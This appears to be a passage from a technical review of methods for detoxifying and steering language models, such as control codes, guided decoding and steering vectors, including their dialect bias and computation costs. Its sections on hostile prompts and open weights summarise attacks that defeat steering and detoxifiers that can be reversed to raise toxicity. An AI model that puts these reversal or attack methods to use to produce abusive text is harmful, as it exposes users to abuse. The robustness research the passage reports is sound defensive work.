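| Toxicity probability (Perspective), unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity probability (Perspective), strictest filter | 0.22 | 0.14 |
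| Average human rating, unfiltered | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average human rating, strictest filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored continuations of AAE prompts as more toxic both before and after filtering. The human ratings show no clear difference, given standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04.

Filtering also made the model worse at predicting AAE. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on AAE tweets (5.53) than on White-aligned ones (4.77), and filtering widened the gap. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Filtering raised the loss most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best of the four ethnic groups tested.

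Choosing the best of four samples raised the loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13 for every group. This is only weak evidence that the method is fairer because, as noted earlier, rejecting samples can remove almost all text about a subject while barely raising the loss.

### What a code learns from the same labels

Xu and colleagues predicted that models with control codes would probably show the same bias, but they did not train one. Their GeDi results provide some indirect evidence, because the small model that guides GeDi is trained with codes and learned from the labels to treat African American English as a sign of toxicity. However, they tested that model only as a guide, and mostly at amplified strengths.

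The prediction follows from how codes work. If annotators often mark harmless AAE as toxic, the model learns that AAE belongs with the "toxic" code. Asking for "nontoxic" text then makes AAE less likely. By Bayes' rule, the odds of AAE against other English change as follows:

odds with the code = odds without it × p("nontoxic" label | AAE) / p("nontoxic" label | other English)

On the tweets that Welbl and colleagues scored, a cutoff of 0.5 would label 72.1% of those in AAE and 84.6% of those in White-aligned English "nontoxic". The ratio is 0.85, so the "nontoxic" code would lower the odds of AAE relative to White-aligned English by about 15%. Guided decoding with a classifier that had learned these labels perfectly would have the same effect.

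This bias is modest, but two common choices can make it much larger. Amplifying the code raises the ratio to a power, so the odds of AAE would fall to 0.45 of their original value at a strength of 5, and to 0.20 at a strength of 10. A strict threshold can have a similar effect without amplification. If 5% of other sentences (roughly the overall share in Korbak and colleagues' model) but only 1% of AAE sentences received the "good" code, the odds of AAE would fall to a fifth of their original value.

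The "good" code would also cover few examples of AAE. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a dialect classifier to estimate how much AAE there is in the corpora used to train language models. It identified AAE in 0.08% of documents in the Pile, from which Korbak and colleagues drew their 1.95 million documents. At that rate, Korbak and colleagues' training data would include about 1,600 such documents, and if 5% of their sentences were "good", that code would cover the equivalent of about 80 documents. Even with perfect labels, a model could hardly learn from so little text how people write politely in AAE.

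A coded model should still understand AAE better than a model trained on filtered text, because it learns to predict the mislabelled sentences under the "toxic" code, whereas filtering removes them. But if the developer puts "nontoxic" before every prompt, the model may predict poorly what follows a prompt in AAE, because that combination was rare in training. Leaving out the code would avoid this but also remove the protection against toxic output. A direct test would measure a coded model's loss on the paired tweets under each code and with no code.

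A separate code for dialect might help. If users could ask for text that is both nontoxic and in AAE, the difference in labelling between dialects would no longer matter, because all the candidate text would be in AAE. The model would still favour the kinds of AAE that the toxicity classifier labels nontoxic. The dialect labels would also have to be reliable, and current ones are not. Deas and colleagues recruited native speakers of AAE to annotate web texts that the dialect classifier had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE, and the annotators found recognisable features of AAE in only 23% of them. Many of the texts classified as AAE were lists of search terms and artists' names.

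Labels don't have to come from a toxicity classifier. Castillo and colleagues built MANCELLE's vocabulary from features in the hidden states of Gemma 3 and used a language model to pick out the clear ones, so no annotator had to decide which posts were toxic. But if a feature responded to both hostility and AAE, steering away from it would also suppress the dialect.

### Errors in the weights and errors in a classifier

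Training with control codes builds labelling errors into the language model's weights, so correcting them means relabelling the text and training again. In guided decoding, the errors are in a separate classifier or guide model, which the developer can replace without changing the base model.

A steering vector is similarly easy to replace, and its bias is easy to trace. Suppose writing in AAE shifts a model's hidden states by a vector d, whatever the content. If AAE makes up 10% of the texts labelled toxic and 2% of those labelled nontoxic, the difference between the two averages is

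v = (effect of toxicity) − 0.08 · d

Adding v at a strength of 5 therefore moves every hidden state 0.4 · d away from AAE. If the developer chose example texts with the same share of AAE in both groups, the second term would be zero.

Post-hoc interventions that train the model further lose this advantage, because they also write the error into the weights. Many developers train chat assistants with reward models, which score possible answers according to human preferences. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them. When the researchers used rules to translate prompts and answers into AAE, the reward models picked the answer people preferred less often, with accuracy falling by 4 percentage points on average. All 17 also scored the translated answers lower than the originals. On pairs written by people, however, six models scored White-aligned English higher,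 nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no clear difference. Some of the penalty may therefore have been for unnatural translations.

Replacing a classifier helps only if a better one exists, and recent audits still find these errors. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including Perspective and OpenAI's. Replacing a word for a majority group with "gay" in otherwise identical sentences raised the score by 0.24 on average. The services differed considerably. Neutral sentences that merely mentioned a group made up 27% of the false alarms examined from Microsoft's service but 6% of those from Perspective.

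Deas and colleagues found that 13 of 16 automatic filters for training data were more likely to remove African American English (AAE) than White-aligned English. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four such filters with three guardrails, which are models that check text during use. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the figures were 68.3% and 43.6%. Human annotators would have kept 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged. But there were only two annotators, and the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure doesn't give the usual rate of false alarms.

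Safety methods can avoid a large dialect penalty. In *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety methods for image generators, PromptGuard blocked 43.6% of harmless prompts in African American English, about 23 percentage points more than in standard English. Another method, SLD, blocked fewer than 1% in every dialect tested. A developer using a post-hoc intervention could compare such methods and switch to one with a smaller penalty.

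Even a perfect toxicity classifier would not make a model treat the dialects equally, because the base model has its own bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six chat models with 14 to 70 billion parameters favoured standard English continuations even after text in AAE. The researchers reduced this bias by adding a vector at four layers, calculated as the average difference between hidden states for AAE and standard English. This worked about twice as well as the best of the alternatives they tried, which included prompting and finetuning, and largely preserved fluency in standard English.

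## Hostile prompts and who holds the switch

Some users deliberately try to make a model produce abusive text. A hostile prompt can overcome either a control code or a post-hoc intervention. Users who have the model's weights don't need such a prompt, because they can change the code or switch off the intervention.

### Why later text can outweigh a code

A "nontoxic" code is evidence that the coming text is civil, and an insult after the code is evidence that it isn't. A model that predicts well has to combine the two, and by Bayes' rule each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds. Suppose that one text in ten is abusive, but only one in a hundred of those labelled "nontoxic", because the labeller missed a few. Suppose also that each hostile sentence is five times as likely in an abusive text as in a civil one:

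| Hostile sentences so far | Chance that the text is civil, no code | Chance that the text is civil, "nontoxic" code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99% |
| 1 | 64% | 95% |
| 2 | 26% | 80% |
| 3 | 7% | 44% |
| 4 | 1% | 14% |

In this example the code offsets about one and a half hostile sentences. With perfect labels, no abusive text would carry the "nontoxic" code, so no amount of hostile context could outweigh the code. But a trained model only approximates Bayes' rule, and the approximation is probably worst for combinations that were rare in training, such as a "nontoxic" code followed by a long stretch of abuse.

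A code at the start also becomes less informative as the text grows. In Korbak and colleagues' training data, each "good" token described only the sentence after it, so a single "good" at the start of a sample is only indirect evidence about the tenth sentence. Their model trained with codes became more toxic as the adversarial prompts improved. CTRL's Wikipedia code lost most of its advantage when a prompt followed it.

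Steering vectors face the same competition. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 whether it would say certain things. Before each question they placed up to 128 example answers, all typical of a persona such as a narcissist or a psychopath. They also steered the model towards or away from the persona with a fixed vector. The log odds that the model answered in character closely followed

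log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^r

Here N is the number of examples, m is the steering strength, and b is the model's initial inclination. The constants a and γ set how much steering and examples count, and r is below 1, so each further example counts for less. The formula predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. The persona becomes the more likely one when the log odds reach zero, at

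N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/r)

With invented values of −4 for b, 1 for γ and 0.5 for r, an unsteered model has even odds of answering in character after 16 examples. Steering that subtracts another 4 from the log odds raises this to 64 examples. The steering vector subtracts a fixed amount while the effect of the examples keeps growing, so it delays the change but doesn't prevent it. The change is also fairly sudden. Without steering, the chance of an answer in character rises from 27% at 9 examples to 73% at 25, so a safety test with short prompts can miss a failure that appears in a long conversation.

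These were yes-or-no answers rather than abusive prose, and the formula failed at very high steering strengths. The vectors had no clear effect on one other model, Phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test control codes, but a code that appears once would presumably also shift the log odds by a roughly constant amount. A vector can also affect more than its target. In *Stories in Space* (2026), which tracks a model's internal estimates of emotions as a story unfolds, steering for sadness also changed the estimate for anger.

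### When almost every likely word is toxic

Guided decoding can avoid toxic text only if the base model's candidates for the next word include an acceptable one. DExperts, for example, only reorders a shortlist of the base model's most likely tokens, cut off once their combined probability reaches 0.9. Suppose that after a hostile prompt the base model gives "scum" a probability of 0.55, "filth" 0.35 and all other words together 0.10. The two insults fill the shortlist, so one of them comes next however strong the guidance is.

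Dropping the shortlist would help. If a classifier estimated the chance of a nontoxic text at 0.02 after either insult and 0.6 after any other word, reweighting would cut the probability of an insult from 90% to 23%. But the program could then also pick nonsense from the thousands of unlikely words that the shortlist is meant to exclude.

An experiment on GPT-2 Large suggests that this situation is common. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) compared 5,000 creative writing prompts with the 5,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. After the writing prompts, toxic words were mostly among the unlikely candidates for the next word, so restricting sampling to the likeliest candidates made the text less toxic. After the toxic prompts, toxic words were among the likeliest candidates, and the same restriction made the text more toxic. Beam search, which looks for the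 most probable text overall, increased toxicity further.

The researchers then built a detoxifier from the model's own output. They finetuned a small GPT-2 on 130,000 texts that GPT-2 had written, mostly abusive ones produced in response to toxic prompts. At each step, the program took the large model's ten most likely tokens and favoured those to which the finetuned model gave the lowest probability. On a scale from 0 to 100, average toxicity after toxic prompts fell from 49 to 26. This was still higher than the unsteered model's average of 22 after ordinary prompts.

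Results on sentiment show that opposing prompts weaken both routes. When Liu and colleagues asked for positive text, every method did far worse on prompts that led GPT-2 to negative text. The reverse test had the same outcome:

| Method | Negative text after neutral prompts | Negative text after positive prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL, one-star code | 62% | 21% |
| PPLM | 61% | 10% |
| GeDi | 91% | 60% |
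| DExperts | 96% | 64% |

CTRL's code lost about two-thirds of its success rate, and GeDi and DExperts lost about one-third. Part of that difference may be because GeDi and DExperts amplify their guidance, while CTRL's code acted at its ordinary strength.

Some prompts defeat nearly every intervention, such as the 327 that drew highly toxic text from every model Gehman and colleagues tested. Many of the worst prompts were toxic themselves. The harmless ones often ended with an open quotation mark or an unfinished phrase such as "full of", which leaves few natural ways to continue.

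A method that estimates where a sentence is heading could steer it away from toxic text before it gets there. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) describes one such method, LTLA, which lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.015 and raised the perplexity of its output only from 25.6 to 29.8. The paper tested LTLA on RealToxicityPrompts but didn't report results for hostile prompts separately, so it is unclear how much looking ahead helps when the prompt itself is abusive.

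### A control channel that the text cannot change

Castillo and colleagues designed MANCELLE to keep its labels effective when the text points the other way. The larger version has 3 billion parameters. They prepared its data and trained it as follows:

1. They cut 54 billion tokens of educational web pages into segments of roughly 256 tokens. At 15% of the boundaries between segments, they replaced the rest of the document with the rest of another one.
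2. They ran every segment separately through Gemma 3, an open Google model. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into features that are mostly inactive at any moment, listed the features present in the segment. Because Gemma never saw the preceding text, these features describe only the segment itself.
3. They filtered and grouped the 65,536 possible features into MANCELLE's vocabulary of 844 labels.
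4. For each segment, the program chose up to 48 labels that were strongly present and up to 48 to mark as absent. After a splice, the absent labels were those that the original continuation would have had.
5. An encoder turned the labels into vectors. The decoder, the part that writes text, consulted these vectors at every layer, but nothing flowed back from the decoder to the encoder.
6. The decoder learned to predict the next token and also, with a smaller weight, the labels of the next segment.

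Splicing matters because text and labels usually agree. A page about gardening mostly continues with gardening, so a model can ignore a gardening label and still predict the text well. After a splice, the model needs the labels to predict what comes next, and even the absent ones help by ruling out the continuation that the earlier text suggests.

Because the connection is one-way, no text in MANCELLE's prompt can alter what the encoder computes from a given set of labels. In an ordinary model, the hidden states of later tokens mix a code with everything that comes after it. MANCELLE's decoder still uses both text and labels to choose a word, so the two can still compete, and training only makes the decoder rely more on the labels.

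When nobody supplies labels, MANCELLE predicts which labels the next segment will have, passes the highest- and lowest-scoring ones to the encoder, and writes the segment conditioned on them. It bases these predictions on the text so far, so whoever writes the prompt regains influence over the labels. To steer the model, the developer replaces some or all of the predictions with chosen labels. In the robustness tests, Castillo and colleagues used the highest steering strength, at which the chosen labels replaced the predictions completely.

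### How much steering survived an attack

The researchers asked each model to answer ordinary questions while including an unrelated concept, such as ecology or mortgages. A language model scored the concept's presence in each answer from 0 to 2. Attackers then added text to the question to try to remove the concept from the answer while keeping the answer fluent.

The table gives the concept score before and after three kinds of attack, averaged over 50 concepts. In the first, a language model repeatedly revised the added text. In the second, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning wrote it. The third used learned vectors in place of real words, which requires access to the model's weights.

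| Model and method | Revised text | Trained attacker | Learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE, labels | 1.33 → 1.23 | 1.38 → 1.33 | 1.30 → 1.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B), prompt | 1.24 → 0.32 | 1.22 → 0.27 | 1.25 → 0.56 |
| SmolLM3 (3B), prompt | 1.22 → 0.24 | 1.20 → 0.35 | 1.22 → 0.41 |
| Pythia (2.8B), finetuned to follow such prompts | 1.66 → 1.41 | 1.65 → 1.14 | 1.66 → 0.56 |

Against the revised text, MANCELLE kept 92% of its score, compared with 26% for Qwen and 19% for SmolLM3, even though those two are stronger models trained on more than 20 times as many tokens. These percentages understate the gap because answers score about 0.3 with no steering. Measured from that baseline, MANCELLE kept about nine-tenths of its effect and the two prompted models kept almost nothing. This makes sense because prompt steering puts the developer's instruction in the same text as the attacker's, where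 a later instruction can contradict it.

Castillo and colleagues finetuned Pythia, an older base model, on the steered conversations they had written for MANCELLE, with the concept stated in the prompt. Against the revised text, Pythia kept 85% of its score and still scored higher than MANCELLE. It lost this advantage against the trained attacker, which undid the steering for 21 of the 47 concepts that Pythia had expressed well, compared with 2 of 37 for MANCELLE. Finetuning can therefore make prompts fairly robust to weaker attacks, but MANCELLE held up better against stronger ones.

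These models differ in training data and design as well as in how they receive instructions. For a closer comparison, the researchers trained a 412-million-parameter MANCELLE and an ordinary 399-million-parameter model on the same data. After each attack, the small MANCELLE scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the best method on the ordinary model scored at most 0.83. But the ordinary model had also scored lower before the attacks, and it kept a similar share of its score. So the experiment is good evidence that the labels steer more strongly, but weaker evidence that they resist attack better.

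It also can't separate the effect of pretraining with labels from that of the one-way encoder, because the ordinary model had neither. A model pretrained with the same labels inserted in its text as tokens would show whether the separate channel is necessary. Castillo and colleagues did test splicing separately at this size. It raised MANCELLE's steering score by 12% at full strength but made little difference to robustness, perhaps because all these small models followed instructions poorly, including the attacker's.

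### What the tests leave open for toxicity

None of these tests involved toxic language. The attacker was trying to remove a concept the developer wanted, whereas a detoxified model has to keep toxic text out when a user tries to elicit it. In a separate experiment without attackers, Castillo and colleagues steered models away from concepts. Reversing the chosen labels worked well and reduced fluency less with MANCELLE than with the other methods. Describing in words what to avoid backfired, because the program that turned descriptions into labels chose labels for the concept without accounting for the negation. It is still unknown whether suppression survives an attack.

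The labels may also have somewhat reduced the model's general ability. The 3-billion-parameter MANCELLE scored 35.0% on MMLU, while the comparable finetuned Pythia scored 38.6%. MANCELLE averaged 0.317 over six tests and Pythia averaged 0.338, on a scale where random guessing scores zero. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap to their small corpus, which was repeated almost ten times during MANCELLE's training.

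That explanation fits the smaller models less well. The 412-million-parameter MANCELLE averaged 0.154 on the same tests, against 0.221 for the ordinary model, although both trained for the same number of steps on nearly the same amount of distinct text. Another ordinary model, with a decoder identical to MANCELLE's and no encoder, scored 0.213. Learning to depend on labels may therefore itself reduce performance, at least at this size.

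An attacker who can change the model's internal states gets around much of the protection. The researchers subtracted a vector for the concept from the hidden states and measured how much of the score they could remove while keeping fluency at at least 80% of its original level. In the more damaging of two versions of this attack, MANCELLE lost 39% of its score, while the post-hoc methods on the other models lost between 10% and 65%. Prompt steering was among the least affected. When the learned-vector attack could also set a second group of vectors that MANCELLE adds inside its layers, the score fell from 1.33 to 0.38.

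### Open weights

Both of these attacks require the weights, but someone who has the weights can usually get toxic text without an attack. They can set MANCELLE's labels directly. In a model trained with toxicity codes, they can omit the "nontoxic" code or use the "toxic" one. ATCON was trained with a "toxic" code, but Gehman and colleagues tested only the "nontoxic" one, so their results don't show how toxic the text under the "toxic" code would have been.

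A developer could delete the "toxic" code before releasing the model, but the model's weights would still hold what it learned from the toxic text. A replacement for the code can be as short as the 100 learned tokens that DetoxiGen uses to make a model write toxic comments. Those tokens worked on models that had never had a toxicity code, so misuse is possible without one, although having one makes it easier.

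Guidance is even easier to escape because it isn't part of the model, so whoever runs the base model decides whether to run the guide as well. Many detoxifiers can also be reversed to make text more toxic. In DExperts, a negative strength swaps the roles of the expert and the anti-expert. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that nearly the same mechanism as theirs could produce more toxic text, but judge that the benefits of publishing outweigh this risk.

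Xu, He and colleagues tested such a reversal. When their program chose among 40 candidate tokens and favoured those with the highest probability under the toxic model, average toxicity rose from 47 to 60 after toxic prompts and from 21 to 28 after ordinary ones. The reversal needed no new training, and the researchers warn that others could abuse it. Filtering the training data leaves less toxic behaviour to bring back, but further training on toxic documents can add it, as it did for GPT-2.

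### Models on a provider's servers

A company that runs the model itself can keep control of the switch by adding the "nontoxic" code to every prompt, or running the guide alongside the model, and returning only the finished text. If the code is a special token, the company can also stop users from supplying their own by setting the program that converts typed text into tokens never to produce it. CTRL's codes, however, are ordinary words and web addresses, which anyone can type. The company could still allow the "toxic" code for selected customers, such as researchers who need abusive examples to train a classifier.

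Even when the host of a model controls the switch, users can still write hostile prompts. MANCELLE's results are most relevant in this setting, because users who can only send text can't insert learned vectors or alter hidden states and are limited to the kinds of attack that MANCELLE resisted best.

Customers who want to add their own detoxification to a hosted model can use only the methods that the provider's interface supports. PPLM needs the hidden states, which hosted services don't normally expose. The method in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* doesn't need token probabilities, but it has to feed altered embeddings into the model, which an interface that accepts only text doesn't allow. DExperts needs only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which OpenAI's interface provided when Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.

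If an interface reveals next-token probabilities, customers can use them to steer the model toward toxic text as well as away from it, at least among the tokens the interface lists. A provider can prevent this by returning only text, but customers who want cleaner output then have to reject or rewrite finished responses.

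## Computation, labels and changing the rules

Each rejection of a finished response wastes the computation that produced it. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), a paper on activation steering, divides the computation needed for steering into one-time training, set-up for each new concept, and extra work for each generated token. Control codes require nearly all their added computation during training, while decoding-time methods mostly add to the set-up and per-token work.

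### What labels add to training

Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL for about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, or roughly 86,000 core-hours. A model of the same size without control codes would have taken almost as long to train, because CTRL's codes came with the text and took up at most about one token in 256.

Codes from a classifier take more computation, since a second model has to read the whole corpus. MANCELLE needed a lot because its labels came from Gemma 3, a model of about its own size. Castillo and colleagues report that labelling took 5 to 10% of the compute budget, and the share was that low only because they labelled 54 billion tokens and repeated them to train on about 500 billion. They estimate that labelling enough text to train without repetition would take around half as much computation as the pretraining. The labelled dataset also takes up 2.7 terabytes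 when compressed.

A rule of thumb shows when labelling is expensive. A transformer performs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because computing the gradients is roughly twice as much work as reading. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, and a labeller with M parameters needs 2MD to read the same text. Labelling adds the fraction

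r = 2MD / 6ND = M / 3N

With a labeller as large as the model, r is one third, the same order as Castillo and colleagues' estimate. But a toxicity classifier with 100 million parameters would add about 1% to the computation needed to train a 3-billion-parameter model, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would add 0.4% for a 300-billion-parameter model. The figure of one half applies to rich labels on a small model, and simple toxicity codes should need far less computation.

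During generation, an ordinary control code adds one token to the input. MANCELLE again needs more computation, because its encoder has as many layers as the part that generates the text and processes up to 96 labels for every segment.

### What steering adds to each token

Krause and colleagues timed GPT-2 XL at 0.060 seconds per token on its own, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. At those speeds, a 256-token text would take 15 seconds with GPT-2 XL alone, 24 seconds with GeDi and more than 13 minutes with PPLM. PPLM is slow because it runs the large model forwards and backwards several times for every token.

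GeDi's cost depends mainly on the size of its guide. The guide has 345 million parameters and runs twice per token, once under each code, while GPT-2 XL runs once with 1.5 billion. By that count, guidance should add 46%, and the measured increase was 58%. For a guide with G parameters, the added fraction is roughly

s = 2G / N

Using an expert and an anti-expert, each as large as the base model, would triple the computation. This is consistent with *TRACE Back from the Future*, which reports that GeDi and DExperts take two to three times as long as the base model to generate text.

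The same guide adds proportionally less computation to a larger model. *DoubtLess* (2026) describes a method for shortening the reasoning of language models. The method contrasts a small model's predictions in a brief and a verbose style, much as DExperts contrasts its two models. The small model has 0.6 billion parameters, and running it twice per step adds about 4% to the operations of a 32-billion-parameter model. A toxicity guide of that size would add the same 4%, but it might be too weak to steer such a large model well. GeDi's guide, by comparison, was almost a quarter the size of its base model.

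Activation steering needs even less arithmetic. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calculates that adding a fixed vector to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 increases computation by about 0.00003%. The actual running time depends on the software. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026), Singh, Xu and colleagues removed toxic directions from the last hidden state, which added about 0.0005 seconds per token to every model they tested. This increased the time per token by 3% for Mistral 7B and 6% for the much smaller GPT-2 Medium. Average toxicity on provocative prompts fell from 50% to 31% for Mistral 7B, but toxicity hardly changed for GPT-2 Medium.

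*CausalDetox* (2026), which steers selected attention heads, reports a much larger slowdown, from 1.35 to 2.72 seconds per input. Inefficient research code is a more likely cause than the paper's explanation, additional computation as the model runs, because steering involves very little arithmetic.

Waiting time can also understate the computation when a method generates text in parallel. With TIDE, the method that adjusts a prompt's embeddings, Llama 3.1 took 9 seconds per prompt on average, according to *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. The median was 3.3 seconds, and a few very toxic prompts that needed many rounds raised the average. RAD, a guided-decoding method, took 1 second. But TIDE generates 17 trial continuations in parallel each round and needed about three rounds, so it produced roughly 50 continuations to deliver one.

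Choosing among finished samples can add little computation if the program stops at the first acceptable one. If it draws up to four samples and each has a 90% chance of passing the classifier, it draws 1.11 on average, an increase of 11%, well below GeDi's. After a hostile prompt, where perhaps 30% would pass, the average rises to 2.5. The user also has to wait for the whole response, because the program can't show any of it until the classifier has scored it.

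### Where the two costs meet

Generating a token takes about 2N operations, so guidance adds 2Ns for each one. Labelling adds 6NDr once. The costs are equal after T generated tokens, where

2N · s · T = 6ND · r, and therefore T = 3rD / s

With D at 500 billion, as for MANCELLE, and GeDi's s of 0.58, T is 129 billion tokens if r is 0.05 and 1.3 trillion if r is 0.5. Beyond that point the coded model is cheaper. The table repeats the calculation for other methods:

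| Post-hoc method | s | Break-even at r = 0.05 | Break-even at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM on GPT-2 XL | 51 | 1.5 billion tokens | 15 billion |
| GeDi on GPT-2 XL | 0.58 | 129 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| TRACE | 0.1 | 750 billion | 7.5 trillion |
| 0.6-billion-parameter guide on a 32-billion-parameter model | 0.04 | 1.9 trillion | 19 trillion |
| Removing toxic directions from Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 2.5 trillion | 25 trillion |

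A service that writes a million 500-token responses a day would generate 129 billion tokens in less than nine months, 1.3 trillion in seven years and 2.5 trillion in about fourteen. Most models would be obsolete by then, so if steering adds little computation per token and labeling takes a lot, steering would usually use less over a model's lifetime.

The table combines figures from models of different sizes, although both r and s shrink as the base model grows. Substituting r = M/3N and s = 2G/N into the formula removes the base model's size altogether:

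T = MD / 2G

If the labeller and the guide are the same size, T is D/2. Codes then take less total computation than the guide once the model has generated more than half as many tokens as it was trained on, whatever the model's size. For Qwen 2.5 and SmolLM3, which were each trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, that would be more than 5 trillion generated tokens.

These estimates leave out several factors, some of which favor codes. A guide has to process the user's prompt as well as the response. With a 2,000-token prompt and a 200-token response, it processes 11 tokens for every one that the model generates, so the break-even point comes about 11 times sooner. But inserting a code before every sentence makes the training text 4% longer if sentences average 25 tokens, which takes more computation than a small classifier would.

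The formula also counts operations, while the values of s for GeDi, PPLM, TRACE and Mistral come from measured times. A provider that serves many users at once may see different ratios. The estimate leaves out the computation needed to build the guide, which took less than a day on one GPU for GeDi, and to find a good steering strength. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that activation steering is very sensitive to this setting and one strength often works poorly across different inputs. Even TIDE, which needs no training, required a search over 126 combinations of settings on about 100 prompts for GPT-2 alone.

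Above all, the formula holds only if both methods remove the same amount of toxicity and do the same damage to the text, which no experiment has established. It also doesn't apply to post-hoc interventions that change the weights, because these add no computation during generation. *UniDetox* (2025) describes a set of detoxifying texts that researchers extracted once from GPT-2 XL. Further training on these texts also made OPT, Falcon and Llama 2 models with about 7 billion parameters less toxic. Such a method needs a small amount of computation once for each model, and would use less in total than either codes or guidance.

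### When the definition changes

Definitions of toxicity don't stay fixed for the life of a model. A company may decide to allow profanity but not insults, or discover that its classifier penalises a dialect. With guided decoding, only the classifier or guide has to change. *TRACE Back from the Future* lists how long different methods take to train for a new attribute:

| Method | Training time for a new attribute |
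|---|---|
| Further training on suitable text | 16 hours |
| GeDi | 5 hours |
| DExperts | 3 minutes to 16 hours |
| TRACE | 10 seconds |

The times come from different GPUs, so only the large differences mean much. TRACE is fast because it separates predicting the text from judging it. The developer first trains a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of text model, to imitate the base model. This happens once for each base model. The classifier then gives every token w a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights:

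p(nontoxic | text) = weight(w₁) · weight(w₂) · … · weight(wₙ)

Both parts are simple enough that the program can compute an exact average over all the continuations the hidden Markov model might produce, while GeDi only approximates this average. Adding a new attribute requires only a new list of weights. To combine two attributes, such as "political" and "nontoxic", the program multiplies their weights for each token, without new training.

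TRACE scores toxicity by multiplying weights, so it can't detect an insult made entirely of harmless words, and neural classifiers predicted toxicity more accurately. It still reduced GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.026, compared with 0.217 for GeDi. However, the GeDi figure came from earlier work and may be based on a different version of Perspective.

A new steering signal takes about 15 minutes to compute, according to *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026). Changing the base model takes more work, because the developer must recompute the vectors and may need a new guide.

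Correcting a control code by relabelling and retraining takes 6ND(1 + r) operations. With r at 0.05, GeDi could guide the generation of 2.7 trillion tokens with the same computation. Repeating only the last tenth of training would take a tenth of that computation, enough to guide about 270 billion tokens, but Korbak and colleagues found that codes added so late worked less well. Even this shorter retraining would use more computation than guiding 129 billion tokens, the point beyond which codes had originally required less computation than GeDi.

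This comparison is too harsh on control codes if the developer is about to train a new base model anyway, because the revised labels can go into that training run and the only extra work is the labelling. If a fault needs fixing within days, the developer could add a post-hoc intervention to the model trained with control codes until the next version is ready.

Graded codes allow some changes without retraining. Quark's five codes stand for five levels of toxicity. If a model learned such levels in pretraining, a provider could choose a stricter or looser one for each product. But this only moves the threshold along the scale the classifier used. To control profanity separately, the provider would need separate labels for it.

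Fixed codes have the advantage of not depending on an outside service. A model that learned its codes from Perspective's scores will work the same way after Perspective shuts down, but a program that queries Perspective during generation will need another scorer. Guides and classifiers that the developer runs locally also avoid this problem.

### Codes for attributes nobody planned

Castillo and colleagues call the need to choose codes before training "pre-committing". Someone who picks a few labels by hand and later wants a different one has to repeat the whole process. They propose labelling so many properties that some combination can describe almost any new request.

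CTRL already had some of this flexibility, because a user could invent web addresses and combine codes. Keskar and colleagues combined the code for a diet forum with those for translation between English and German, and the model wrote coherent text that used both. Krause and colleagues trained a GeDi guide on four topics and found that it could also steer GPT-2 XL towards topics outside its training when they supplied a keyword as the code.

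MANCELLE's 844 labels group 7,208 features from Gemma's hidden states. To steer towards a new concept without further training, the researchers computed the labels for 72 texts that expressed it and 72 that didn't, then took the difference between the averages. They also built a program that turns a one-sentence description into a set of labels. On 100 concepts not used in training, answers scored 1.31 out of 2 for the presence of the concept when the labels came from examples and 1.14 when they came from a sentence. Qwen 2.5, which was trained on far more text, scored 1.19 with an ordinary written instruction.

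This is a good reply to the objection that codes have to anticipate every use, but only for uses that the labels can describe. Castillo and colleagues chose the 844 labels to cover a corpus of educational web pages, where the language of online abuse is probably rare. They also removed features that a language model judged inconsistent or uninterpretable, and in a check of 150 features they agreed with its judgments about 80% of the time. If two kinds of remark activate the same labels, no combination of labels can separate them. A developer who wanted to allow friendly teasing but exclude bullying would have to check whether the labels distinguish the two.

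Labelling text for a more flexible set of codes also takes more computation. A small classifier is enough for a "toxic" label, but MANCELLE's vocabulary required a model about the size of MANCELLE itself to read every segment. If the developer is sure which attribute matters, narrow codes take much less computation. If the developer is unsure, labelling for a broad vocabulary may take up to half as much computation as pretraining, while a new guide can be made in a few hours when needed.

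### What each method requires access to

A method that is cheap to run may still be unavailable to someone who doesn't control the model. The table lists what the person applying each method needs:

| Method | Access needed | Works if the provider returns only text |
|---|---|---|
| Training with control codes | Training corpus, a labeller and a full training run | No |
| Using codes that a provider has trained | A setting or prompt that accepts the code | Yes, if the provider allows it |
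| Further training, including Quark | Weights, or a finetuning service | No |
| PPLM | Hidden states and gradients | No |
| Fixed steering vector | Hidden states, which the program must be able to change | No |
| TIDE | Input embeddings and a toxicity scorer | No |
| GeDi, DExperts | Next-token probabilities and a guide with matching tokens | No |
| Choosing among samples, rewriting | Finished text and a classifier or rewriting model | Yes |

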